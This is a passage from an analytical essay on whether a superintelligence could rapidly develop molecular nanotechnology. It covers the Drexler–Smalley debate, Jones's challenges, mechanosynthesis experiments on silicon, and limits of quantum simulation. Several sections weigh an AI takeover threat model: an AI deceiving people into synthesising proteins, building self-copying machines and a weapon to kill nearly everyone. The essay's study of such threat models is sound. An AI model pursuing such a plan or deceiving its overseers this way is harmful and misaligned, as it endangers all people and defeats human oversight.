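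The charge about the short list is harder to settle. Drexler had written that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer should change the conditions or choose another product, but this advice assumes that enough good reactions exist. Merkle cited calculations for several tools, including one that removes hydrogen atoms from a surface, but these cover only a handful of reactions. A short list might still be enough. The ribosome repeats essentially one reaction, which joins an amino acid to the end of a chain, and with about twenty kinds of amino acid it makes nearly all the proteins in nature. A diamond factory might also need only a few reactions, provided they could make all its own parts, including new tool tips. Smalley had not ruled this out, though nobody had shown that it was possible.

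### The National Academies' review

Drexler wanted an independent scientific review, and Congress nearly ordered one. An earlier version of the 2003 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his goal. The New Atlantis reports that the final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", which researchers had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the molecular manufacturing study removed.

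The committee for the narrower study considered the broader question anyway. Its findings appeared in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review of federal nanotechnology research.

The committee's discussion of self-assembly applies directly to the mail-order plan and its beaker of proteins. In self-assembly, parts move randomly and stick where they fit. The bacterial ribosome, which has about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, can assemble itself this way in a test tube under the right conditions, so the plan has a natural precedent. But simple self-assembly has no mechanism for correcting errors. If each part has a chance *p* of going in wrongly, a device with *n* parts comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a machine of 55 parts comes out right more than 99 percent of the time, but a machine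 of 100,000 parts comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and correcting mistakes, which requires equipment beyond a beaker.

The committee found that the arguments about mechanosynthesis used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. Researchers had carried out some reactions at chosen sites on a surface, but the tools for building large three-dimensional structures this way did not exist. A model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee thought nobody could yet reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency.

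It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. Drexler had similarly compared his studies to those of spaceflight before Sputnik in his open letter. The comparison suits Kelly's side of the argument as well as Drexler's, because Tsiolkovsky was right that rockets could reach space, but the first satellite didn't fly until 54 years later.

Drexler's supporters welcomed the review, and the Foresight Institute announced it as a call for experiments toward molecular manufacturing. That description is fair, because the committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. But the committee also reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do, and it did not find that the factories would work.

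### Richard Jones's criticisms

The British physicist Richard Jones has engaged with *Nanosystems* more closely than Smalley did. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he writes that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals do not obviously break any physical law. But he objects that many vital components are still "black boxes", and that the machines would be much harder to build than their supporters think.

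Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines. Tiny gears might not keep their shape, because atoms at a bare surface often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters develop a graphite-like coating. Heat also makes parts flex. *Nanosystems* calculated this effect for the tip of a positioning arm, but not for a whole mechanism whose mounting flexes just as much. Friction may also be a problem, because the book's estimates were much too low where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. The proposed motor, which works like an electrostatic generator in reverse, exists only as an outline. It depends on electrons tunnelling across a gap, and the current typically changes about tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre, so a little shaking could disrupt it.

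The machinery would also need an extreme vacuum, because stray molecules of water or oxygen would react with it and permanently damage it. Yet it would have to take in raw materials and send out products. Drexler's argument that a suitable valve is possible relies mainly on the pumps in cell membranes, which selectively move certain molecules. Jones replies that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they can tolerate letting some of the wrong molecules through. This looks like a worse problem for the takeover stories than for Drexler's desktop factory, which could sit inside a vacuum chamber. A diamondoid bacterium would have to take its raw materials from the outside air.

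Jones's last challenge concerns how to get from present technology to the first such machine. Freitas favours starting with scanning probe microscopes, whose tips are fine enough to move single atoms. Drexler prefers to begin with soft, protein-like machines in water and work towards hard ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, lists both Drexler and Jones among those who find the soft path more promising. But Jones expects that path to lead to better soft machines, and he doesn't see how anyone would cross from those to diamond, since the two need incompatible environments and opposite styles of design. His objection is close to Smalley's dilemma about water but more careful, because he asks what would build the first dry machine rather than declaring it impossible, as Smalley did.

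The challenges also affect one another. Friction produces heat, which makes surfaces less stable, and shaking disturbs the motor. Fixing one part could therefore spoil another, so engineers might need many successive rounds of trials instead of solving everything in parallel. A superintelligence could do most of the research Jones requests quickly, because it consists of calculations and simulations. But it is unclear how far anyone could trust the results, and Jones himself wanted frequent checks against reality.

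In a comment under the post, Jones wrote that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working on diamond-based manufacturing, took his concerns seriously enough to include them in its list of technical challenges, which it calls lengthy but "almost certainly incomplete". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* objects that Jones attacks a straw man, because supporters have known since the 1990s that Drexler's first designs were a bit naive. This may be a fair criticism of Jones's jokes about tiny submarines, but his six challenges address specific designs in *Nanosystems*.

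### Possible, but how soon?

Kelly's objection would stand even if Drexler were right against Smalley, because Drexler never described an invention that would arrive in days. He told Smalley that nanofactories would need "a multistage systems engineering effort". Researchers would first use self-assembly, perhaps helped by scanning probes, to build molecular machines that work in solution. These machines would give them limited control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build systems with more control. He did not think that uncoordinated science projects could build nanofactories. According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, he predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist in thirty years.

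The Foresight Institute was more explicit about the need for experiments. It insisted that the technology needs no scientific breakthroughs, but added that developing it would take "considerable trial and error learning", as the Moon landings did. This is nearly Kelly's point, though the institute's members wanted the technology to exist. They were thinking of human engineers, and a superintelligence might need far fewer trials, but the people who had studied the project most closely did not expect anyone to complete it by thought alone.

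Drexler closed his open letter by quoting Smalley's earlier remark that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. Drexler meant the second part as a criticism of Smalley, but the first part applies fairly well to Drexler's own forecast.

### The argument from living cells

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on living cells, which they treat as proof that such machines are possible and as a lower bound on what engineers could build. Their supplement to If Anyone Builds It explains why evolution might miss good designs. Natural selection builds complex things through steps that are each useful on their own. If a design needs five genes, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can hardly favour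 the combination. By their count, freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale, though engineers can easily make them. An arm that positions reactive molecules would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce it.

To show how much room there is for improvement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. The cell is a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might well fail, but they expect that some design could do far better than nature.

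Jones takes nearly the opposite view in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He argues that billions of years of evolution have optimised life for physics at very small scales, where random jostling is constant and surfaces stick to each other. Cells use the jostling to deliver parts and the stickiness to hold them together. Drexler's rigid machines have to resist both, and Jones rates this approach the least likely to deliver results. He would be "very surprised" if people found a better solution to the problem of life than evolution has.

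The two sides are partly measuring different things. Diamond is much stronger than protein, and no living cell could hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Living things, however, have had a very long time to evolve the ability to grow and copy themselves in warm, wet and dirty surroundings. A factory machine could be strong without being good at living in the wild, but Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria need both abilities. Freitas's figures also describe a finished device and give little indication of how to make one.

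Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a way to begin. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can work on other materials. In bone, they guide calcium and phosphorus into a hard crystal. Soft tools can therefore make hard things, which is the best available reply to Jones's question about the path. But bone forms in water at body temperature, while manufacturers grow diamond from hot gas or under enormous pressure, so the example covers only part of the path. Yudkowsky and Soares think the rest is "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They call this their best guess and add that their book's argument doesn't depend on it, because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without nanotechnology.

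Drexler's recent position lies between that of Yudkowsky and Soares and that of Kelly. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he returns to his 1981 plan to design proteins that would serve as the first molecular machines. Protein design turned out to be very hard, and he describes forty years of disappointing progress. He now thinks that AlphaFold and newer AI programs that generate protein designs have removed this obstacle. However, the chain of developments still ahead "remains long", running from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine the speed of progress, so he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Kelly on the cause of the delay. But he gives no date, and he advises readers to set the prospect aside for most purposes. In his view, more ordinary advances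 in robotics, production capacity and automated research will have broadly similar implications without any molecular factories.

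## Laboratory attempts to build with single atoms and molecules

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who defended Drexler's ideas against Smalley, also tried to put them into practice. They led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in 2000 and aimed to build a diamond-based nanofactory. Its history shows how the invention route has gone for people who could work openly.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan

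titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated what had become of the project. The plan had four steps. The researchers would first get mechanosynthesis to work on diamond. They would then program long sequences of reactions to build complex structures, find a way to run huge numbers of them in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

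The Nanofactory Collaboration's own list of publications, last updated in December 2013, has 25 entries, three of them still in preparation. Fifteen are journal articles, and the rest include patent filings, a book and two studies for NASA. As far as titotal could tell, every one was theoretical or computational. titotal thought the research was competent and in good faith, and noted that the group had less money than it wanted.

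### A tool for placing two carbon atoms

The group put much of its effort into a tool that would place a carbon dimer, a pair of bonded carbon atoms, on a diamond surface. Because nothing at this scale can simply grip an object and let go, the tool has to hold the dimer by chemical bonds, press it against the surface until it bonds there too, and then pull away so that the dimer's bonds to the tool break while its bonds to the surface hold.

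The proposed tool was a small cage of diamond-like carbon, with silicon or germanium atoms at the two corners that hold the dimer. Mann, Peng, Freitas and Merkle published the key calculation in 2004. The patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* (Freitas, 2010) gives the figures in electronvolts (eV). Breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV.

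| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the dimer bonds to the surface | 3.53 | 3.69 |
| Energy needed to pull away and keep the dimer | 3.53 | 3.69 |
| Energy needed to pull away and leave the dimer | 5.38 | 4.35 |
| Simulated attempts that left the dimer | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The machine can supply the energy needed to pull the tool away by pulling harder, but taking the dimer back requires less energy than leaving it, by 1.85 eV for silicon and 0.66 eV for germanium. By the patent's own account, this makes the tools better at removing dimers than at placing them.

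The germanium tool succeeded in one of five simulated runs. If ordinary heat had decided the outcome at room temperature, the extra 0.66 eV needed would have made success roughly a one-in-100-billion event. Freitas points out that the simulated system contained far more energy than that, about 17 eV. But this is the ordinary heat of about 220 atoms at room temperature, less than 0.08 eV each, and enough of it would very rarely gather in one bond. The tool's speed may matter more. Each run lasted a trillionth of a second, so the tool pulled away far faster than any real microscope would move. With only five runs, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 62 percent.

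According to the patent, loaded tools that were free to touch each other would also strip hydrogen from one another at room temperature, ruining them. Heat would shift the germanium tool's dimer by up to 0.046 nanometres, close to the 0.054-nanometre error that could put it in the wrong place.

Two years later, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, 2006) reported much better results from a simulation that moved the tool in stages. The germanium tool now worked up to room temperature, and the silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin (about −193 °C) but not at room temperature. The germanium tool could also fit a third dimer between two already in place. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took over 100,000 hours of processor time.

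titotal found it odd that a tool would reliably end up in the state that costs more energy, but didn't claim to know enough about such simulations to judge. One reader suggested that the atoms' vibrations, which a simple comparison of energies leaves out, might tip the balance. Nobody could settle the matter without trying it on real diamond.

### Moriarty's experiments on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler's programme, was the experimenter who tried this. At a 2005 debate described in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he told supporters that nobody had yet managed the programme's most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He still thought the theorists' work deserved a test. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration announced that he had a five-year grant of about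 £1.5 million. He planned to hire a postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students and give them new low-temperature microscopes for this work alone.

Moriarty's team worked on diamond for about ten months and, he told titotal, got only a few blurred images of the surface. Other researchers had already imaged diamond with scanning tunnelling microscopes, which measure a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and the surface. But Moriarty wanted to drive reactions by mechanical force, so he needed an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on the tip. Another group published the first atomic force microscope images to show individual atoms on diamond only in 2010. Without images that sharp, an experimenter could not tell whether a dimer had landed.

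Moriarty's team had more success after switching to silicon. It used a microscope tip to push pairs of silicon atoms back and forth between two positions. Mechanical force alone caused this chemical change, but it added nothing to the surface. The Foresight Institute reported that when Moriarty was asked about the diamond project at a 2013 conference, he said diamond surfaces were very hard to image and to create.

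The theorists hadn't foreseen this because their calculations left out the steps that were difficult in the laboratory. A researcher running a simulation specifies a clean patch of diamond and knows the position of every atom before and after the reaction, while an experimenter has to make the patch, find it again, and work out what happened to it. titotal thinks only a specialist could have predicted the problem.

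A superintelligence, however, would have read the specialists' papers. It might have noticed in 2008 that nobody had published force images of single atoms on diamond, and started with silicon. That would have saved Moriarty ten months, but diamond would have been just as hard to image.

### Carbon on silicon

titotal concluded in 2023 that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", though a reader replied that at least two private companies were pursuing it. One of them had grown out of the old circle. Damian Allis, who ran simulations for it, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to the biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the papers that it has published since December 2025.

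The company began with a problem that affects all such microscopes. The tip is usually a sharpened piece of metal, and nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its end or what will react. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of tip and surface in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon, tens of nanometres wide, where they build. The sharp points are identical molecules standing on the surface below. Each has three legs, a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with a protective iodine atom. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule produces an image of the probe and can then react with it.

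To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the researchers choose a molecule and knock off its iodine cap with a voltage, which leaves a very reactive end. They line this end up with the chosen hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the hydrogen moves to the molecule. They then check the spot with a fresh molecule. The removal worked in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had asked for this step in 2005, but on diamond rather than silicon.

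Adding atoms came next. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) prepared each site by removing two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface, then pressed the molecule's two carbon atoms onto it. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They arranged nine of these pairs in an X and placed a second pair on top of an earlier one to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Three years earlier, titotal had written that putting a single dimer (a pair of atoms) on a surface had turned out to be too hard. It has now been done on silicon, but nobody has done it on diamond.

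These results also weaken Smalley's objection that a sticky tool could not let go, and make titotal's doubt about the 2006 simulation seem less serious. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that had to break was slightly stronger than the one that had to hold (5.200 versus 5.139 eV), yet the right bond broke. The comparison with diamond isn't exact, because the complete transfer releases energy on silicon but requires energy on diamond, according to the 2004 calculation.

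Success depended heavily on how the site was prepared. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of molecule placed carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts, the molecule pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds to carbon differed by at most 0.03 eV, too little to predict the result.

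Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon on purpose. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly by about 0.28 eV. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, including 100 at 77 kelvin instead of 4. Reasoning from calculated energies gave the right design, apparently because the change was larger than the errors in the calculation. This is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that reasoning can reduce the need for experiments. But Blue and colleagues had needed hundreds of earlier trials to learn how to read the images.

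### From eighteen atoms to a machine

These experiments are still a long way from a factory. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary by advocates of freezing the dead for later revival, notes that the operations happen one at a time and each one alters the tool. They also require a very high vacuum and temperatures near those of liquid helium or liquid nitrogen.

Errors also add up. Cowie and colleagues' most complicated structure, two four-carbon chains side by side, took four steps with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, which gives about a 70 percent chance that all four succeed. At 93 percent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 tries. Researchers can find mistakes with the microscope, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom after finding it this way, but each inspection takes time.

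Speed is probably the larger obstacle. A solid diamond machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, about the size of a bacterium, would contain roughly 180 billion atoms. A single tool placing two atoms every second would need about 2,800 years to build it. The Collaboration's third step, running huge numbers of tools in parallel, is therefore essential, and nobody has demonstrated it. The company has so far achieved a version of the first step and begun the second.

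### DNA and proteins

Researchers who work with biological molecules have got much further in the same period. In DNA origami, many short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a chosen shape. Chemists design the strands on a computer, mix them in water, and get enormous numbers of copies of the shape at once. titotal lists spheres, cubes and flasks made this way, as well as a DNA device that researchers used against tumours in mice. A British team has built a molecular arm that picks up, moves and releases a cargo molecule in response to changes in acidity. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, a survey of Drexler's legacy, Ventura (2026) adds AI programs that design proteins, but still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

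These methods can make devices in large numbers, which the microscope can't, so proteins are a sensible first step for the mail-order plan. But the products are soft and mostly work in water, and no experiment has shown such devices building anything like diamond. titotal asks why a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Such machines could be worth using anyway, because there could be trillions of them. However, the reactions CBN has demonstrated need a vacuum and extreme cold, where protein machines would not function, so somebody would have to find different chemistry for them.

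### Forecasts and their assumptions

Supporters have usually been too optimistic about dates. Drexler's thirty-year timeline ended in 2016. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The Collaboration's target of 2030 for commercial nanofactories now looks out of reach without a dramatic change.

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin gave advanced nanotechnology a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving within a couple of decades, assuming transformative AI did not arrive first. He called this a wild guess. In 2023, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. titotal also considered how AI might speed this up, but only over roughly the next decade and assuming no intelligence explosion.

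Both estimates mostly set aside the case of a superintelligence, so they are little guide to what one could do. titotal's estimate also rested partly on the failure to place one dimer, so the 2026 results are a reason to shorten it. It is hard to say by how much, because the remaining steps are larger than the one just completed.

### What a small human effort shows about a superintelligence

Some of titotal's readers objected that a few underfunded researchers tell us almost nothing about a superintelligence. Later history partly supports them, since the field achieved in the 2020s, with more people and money, what it had failed to achieve around 2010. Moriarty planned a team of about six, while Cowie and colleagues' paper has 47 authors and had support from the Canadian government as well as the company.

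The individual steps in these experiments are quick. Barrera and colleagues clean a probe by heating it for five minutes, and none of the steps they describe takes years. Most of the delay must have come from building equipment, making new molecules, and working out what to try next. A superintelligence with a suitable laboratory could presumably do the last of these much faster. Some of the handling is also becoming automatic. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, that positions individual molecules.

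Even the better-funded effort took eight years from the company's purchase to its first published hydrogen removal. An AI that did the same work a hundred times faster would be able to take single atoms off silicon after about a month. titotal expects that ordering parts, preparing samples and finding out why the last experiment failed would still be slow, and thinks people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that attempted all this.

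Commenters on titotal's post also disagreed about how to respond when a frequently cited example fails. One side argued that people who have repeatedly cited diamondoid machines should become somewhat less confident in the general claim if the machines prove infeasible, even if they can name another method. The other side replied, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the general claim never depended on nanotechnology.

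A little probability shows that both sides have a point. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a superintelligence could defeat humanity with some new invention. If that is true, they think there is a 50 percent chance that diamondoid machines would do the job. If it is false, then diamondoid machines can't do it either. On learning that they don't work, this person's confidence should fall to

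*(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67 percent*

Someone who regarded diamondoid machines as only one of many possibilities, with a 5 percent chance of working, would drop from 80 to about 79 percent confidence. Confidence should fall in either case, but the amount depends on how much of it rested on the example. *AGI Ruin* relied on the example fairly heavily, since Yudkowsky described the lower bound from nanotechnology as enough to make the point.

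The example has not failed, however. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 make mechanosynthesis more believable than it was when titotal wrote. They lend much less support to a plan that has to go from proteins in a beaker to working diamond machines, because CBN's researchers relied on custom-built microscopes and specially made molecules to place eighteen carbon atoms.

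## How far calculation can replace experiment

A superintelligence might avoid much slow laboratory work by simulating molecular machines on a computer. Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary matter since the 1920s. titotal doubted that an AI could work out physics from a few webcam frames, but granted that an AI with Internet access could look the laws up. In a 2023 essay, titotal argued that an AI that knew the laws still couldn't make many predictions, because the calculations would take far too long.

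### Why exact answers are out of reach

The Schrödinger equation determines how the electrons in a material behave, and they largely determine which atoms bond and how strongly. Because electrons repel one another, nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. An exact solution assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

titotal imagines a grid with 10 points along each of the three dimensions of space. One electron then has 10^3, or 1,000, possible positions, and *N* electrons have 10^(3*N*) possible arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so merely storing their state would take about 10^84 numbers. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Electrons are identical, so many of the numbers repeat one another, but removing the repeats still leaves about 10^62.

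Physicists therefore approximate. Their most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), tracks only how densely electrons fill each point in space, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. But they have to guess one term in the equation, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler ways that electrons affect one another. The simplest guess, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly. A more accurate method, GW, calculates more of the ways electrons affect one another.

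The time LDA takes grows as *N*^3, and the time GW takes grows as *N*^4. titotal supposes that LDA needs one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that the two methods differ only in how their costs grow:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten times as many electrons in the same time with LDA, but only about 5.6 times as many with GW.

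The 19,000-year figure was somewhat dated even in 2023, because it assumes a conventional GW calculation. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (Wilhelm, Golze and colleagues, 2021) presented a version whose computing time grows between *N*^2 and *N*^3, and used it on strips of graphene with up to 1,734 atoms. *StochasticGW-GPU* (2026) describes rapid calculations for molecules of more than 10,000 atoms, which have more electrons than the system in the last row of the table. titotal is surely right that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, but nobody knows what that limit is.

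### The errors that remain

Faster calculations are not necessarily more accurate. titotal's test case is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps to set the colour of an LED and makes transistors work. According to titotal, no current method can guarantee to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1 percent, however long it runs. LDA is often wrong by a factor of two. Even the best GW results in the essay missed by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

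That claim has held up well. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared band gaps calculated by several methods with measured ones. The most advanced method was wrong by about 0.3 eV on average, roughly a quarter of silicon's band gap. They could use it only on crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer, and they obtained results for 101 of the 171 materials they tried. The project took several million hours of processor time. Their figure for diamond was within 3 percent of the measured one, but only because two errors nearly cancelled.

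But some of the disagreements were probably due to experimental errors. For beryllium selenide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 3.98 eV, while the reference measurement was 5.5 eV. A later experiment found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and the earlier team had apparently measured a different, larger gap in the same material. An AI that could calculate this well might correct a good deal of the existing literature without new experiments.

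### Missing facts

titotal's other limit would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. A calculation for silicon normally describes a perfect crystal, but somebody who wants to know about a particular lump has to say how pure it is, which impurities it contains, and how hot it is. The equations cannot supply these facts. Großmann and colleagues encountered the problem too, since a contaminated surface may have distorted one measurement of barium oxide.

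People are even harder to predict. titotal imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess a password of up to ten characters on its first try. It could do much better than chance by favouring common words. But to learn more from each reply, it would need to model the employee's brain and everything else that affected the reply, such as an argument with the boss or a bad night's sleep. If the password was the name of the employee's first cat, which a previous owner had named, the chat might contain no useful evidence.

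In a LessWrong discussion of these limits, a reader who runs a molecular nanotechnology company wrote that ten thousand brilliant engineers could think for a billion years without working out how many fingers somebody is holding behind their back. The behaviour of a specified molecule, however, does follow from known laws. Whether an AI needs an experiment therefore depends on whether it is missing a calculation or a fact. More thought and better algorithms might overcome a hard calculation, but they cannot reveal an impurity that nobody has recorded.

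### Five modelling tasks

titotal applied these ideas to Yudkowsky's plan with the mail-order proteins, dividing it into five tasks. For each, titotal guessed whether an AI could succeed within the first few tries, with almost no experiments.

| What the AI must model | titotal's guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The people it has to persuade | Easily done | It only has to pass for human briefly, though a small risk of discovery remains |
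| Proteins that form a first nanofactory | Unlikely | It must predict how the proteins behave and interact, as well as their shapes |
| How the first nanofactory builds a second | Not without mistakes | Mistakes here cost little, so the AI could probably manage if the plan is possible at all |
| A weapon that works in every human body | Probably not | Bodies and surroundings vary too much |
| The whole planet, so that the attack kills nearly everyone | Probably not | Conditions vary too much, and people would notice a failed attack |

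titotal put the chance that at least one task is beyond practical reach at more than 99 percent. That is a lot of confidence to draw from what the essay describes as guesses. If the three doubtful tasks each had a 20 percent chance of being feasible, and the chances were independent, all three would be feasible only 0.8 percent of the time, which matches titotal's figure. But an AI that was good enough at simulation for one of them would probably be better at the others too. If the tasks stood or fell together, the chance would be 20 percent.

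The last two tasks may also be easier than they look, because an attacker doesn't have to predict everything about a body to harm it. Many poisons work on nearly everyone, even though nobody has simulated a whole person. The second task is the most serious obstacle, because the AI can't build anything else until some set of proteins works as predicted. titotal doesn't conclude that AI takeover is impossible, and doubts that a real AI would choose this plan.

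### Could a nanobot work first time?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. It accepts that some complex machines work on the first build. An experienced engineer can reasonably expect a new circuit board to work, because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nanomachines have no tested parts like these, so somebody would have to make the parts, see how they fail, and report the details back to the AI. The post argues that the AI would need first-rate laboratories for this work, and that its operators could probably delay the work for years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

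Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same kind of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to call protein folding unsolvable. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve special cases, by choosing proteins that fold especially predictably. AlphaFold 2 then predicted the shapes of natural proteins, rather than only proteins chosen to fold predictably. This is a good reply to arguments from the difficulty of the general problem. No known method is practical for long chains in the worst case, but AlphaFold 2 uses a shortcut that works for most of the proteins people care about.

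But AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of protein structures that experimenters had already measured. Another commenter pointed out that its predictions still have regions of low confidence, particularly in long loops, and that predicting how proteins fold as they interact is a further problem. AlphaFold shows that an AI can get much more out of old experiments than people expected, but it is weaker evidence about diamond-like machines, for which no comparable collection exists.

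Materials science offers a less encouraging precedent. Google DeepMind's GNoME project (2023) combined machine learning with DFT to predict 2.2 million stable crystals. *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon*, another LessWrong post, treats the shortage of data as the field's main obstacle, and its author knows of no new material that has come from GNoME's predictions. *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, by titotal, explains that a chemist who knows a crystal's structure still has to work out how to make it.

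Other commenters proposed ways around the missing data. A designer needs simulations that take a lot of computing only for the basic building blocks, and can use simpler rules for everything made from them, as circuit designers do with transistors. The designer can also leave generous safety margins. One commenter quoted Drexler's observation that engineers, unlike scientists, avoid the unknown. Engineers look up the strength of a particular steel in a table, rather than calculating it from quantum mechanics, and then build the bridge stronger than it needs to be. The post's author answered that the table itself came from experiments, and that finding a reliable design for the first transistor took many more.

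Much of the disagreement is about how much a superintelligence could work out from existing data. In the discussion with the head of the nanotechnology company, one participant suggested that it might notice regularities no human would, invent faster algorithms, or stick to a narrow class of structures that are easy to predict. The company head replied that there is too little data to reveal much more, that published results are sometimes wrong, and that an AI with no laboratory couldn't tell which ones. The two also disagreed about whether the 10,000 engineers could design nanotechnology without useful experiments, given perfect memories, a billion years and a large but fixed supply of computing. One put the chance at about 40 percent and the other at zero.

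The experiments on silicon support the commenters who would choose predictable structures. Blue and colleagues could not calculate which of two almost equally strong bonds would break. After they redesigned the molecule to make the difference in strength much larger, it worked every time.

### Better functionals from machine learning

In 2023 titotal expected machine learning to make calculations faster but mostly not more accurate, because a program trained on DFT results inherits the errors of DFT. The essay allowed that a learned functional might improve on this, but the best-known attempt, DeepMind's 2021 functional, had not gone well. titotal later described a test by outside researchers in which DeepMind's functional gave no answer for about 30 percent of the compounds of transition metals (such as iron and copper) they tried. A colleague of titotal's was extremely sceptical that any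 learned functional could be smooth enough to work reliably.

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft have since done considerably better. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, they trained a functional called Skala on about 400,000 differences in energy between molecules or their parts. They calculated most of these with slower methods that are accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole (about 0.04 eV per molecule), which chemists call chemical accuracy. On a broad set of 55 chemical tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the established functionals they tested, a hybrid, which is a type that needs more computation. The two hybrids they timed took roughly three to six times as long as Skala for one part of the calculation.

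Skala is slightly less smooth than the older functionals, but Luise and colleagues found the differences acceptable. The expectation that machine learning would only make calculations faster therefore looks outdated, at least for the lighter elements that Skala handles best.

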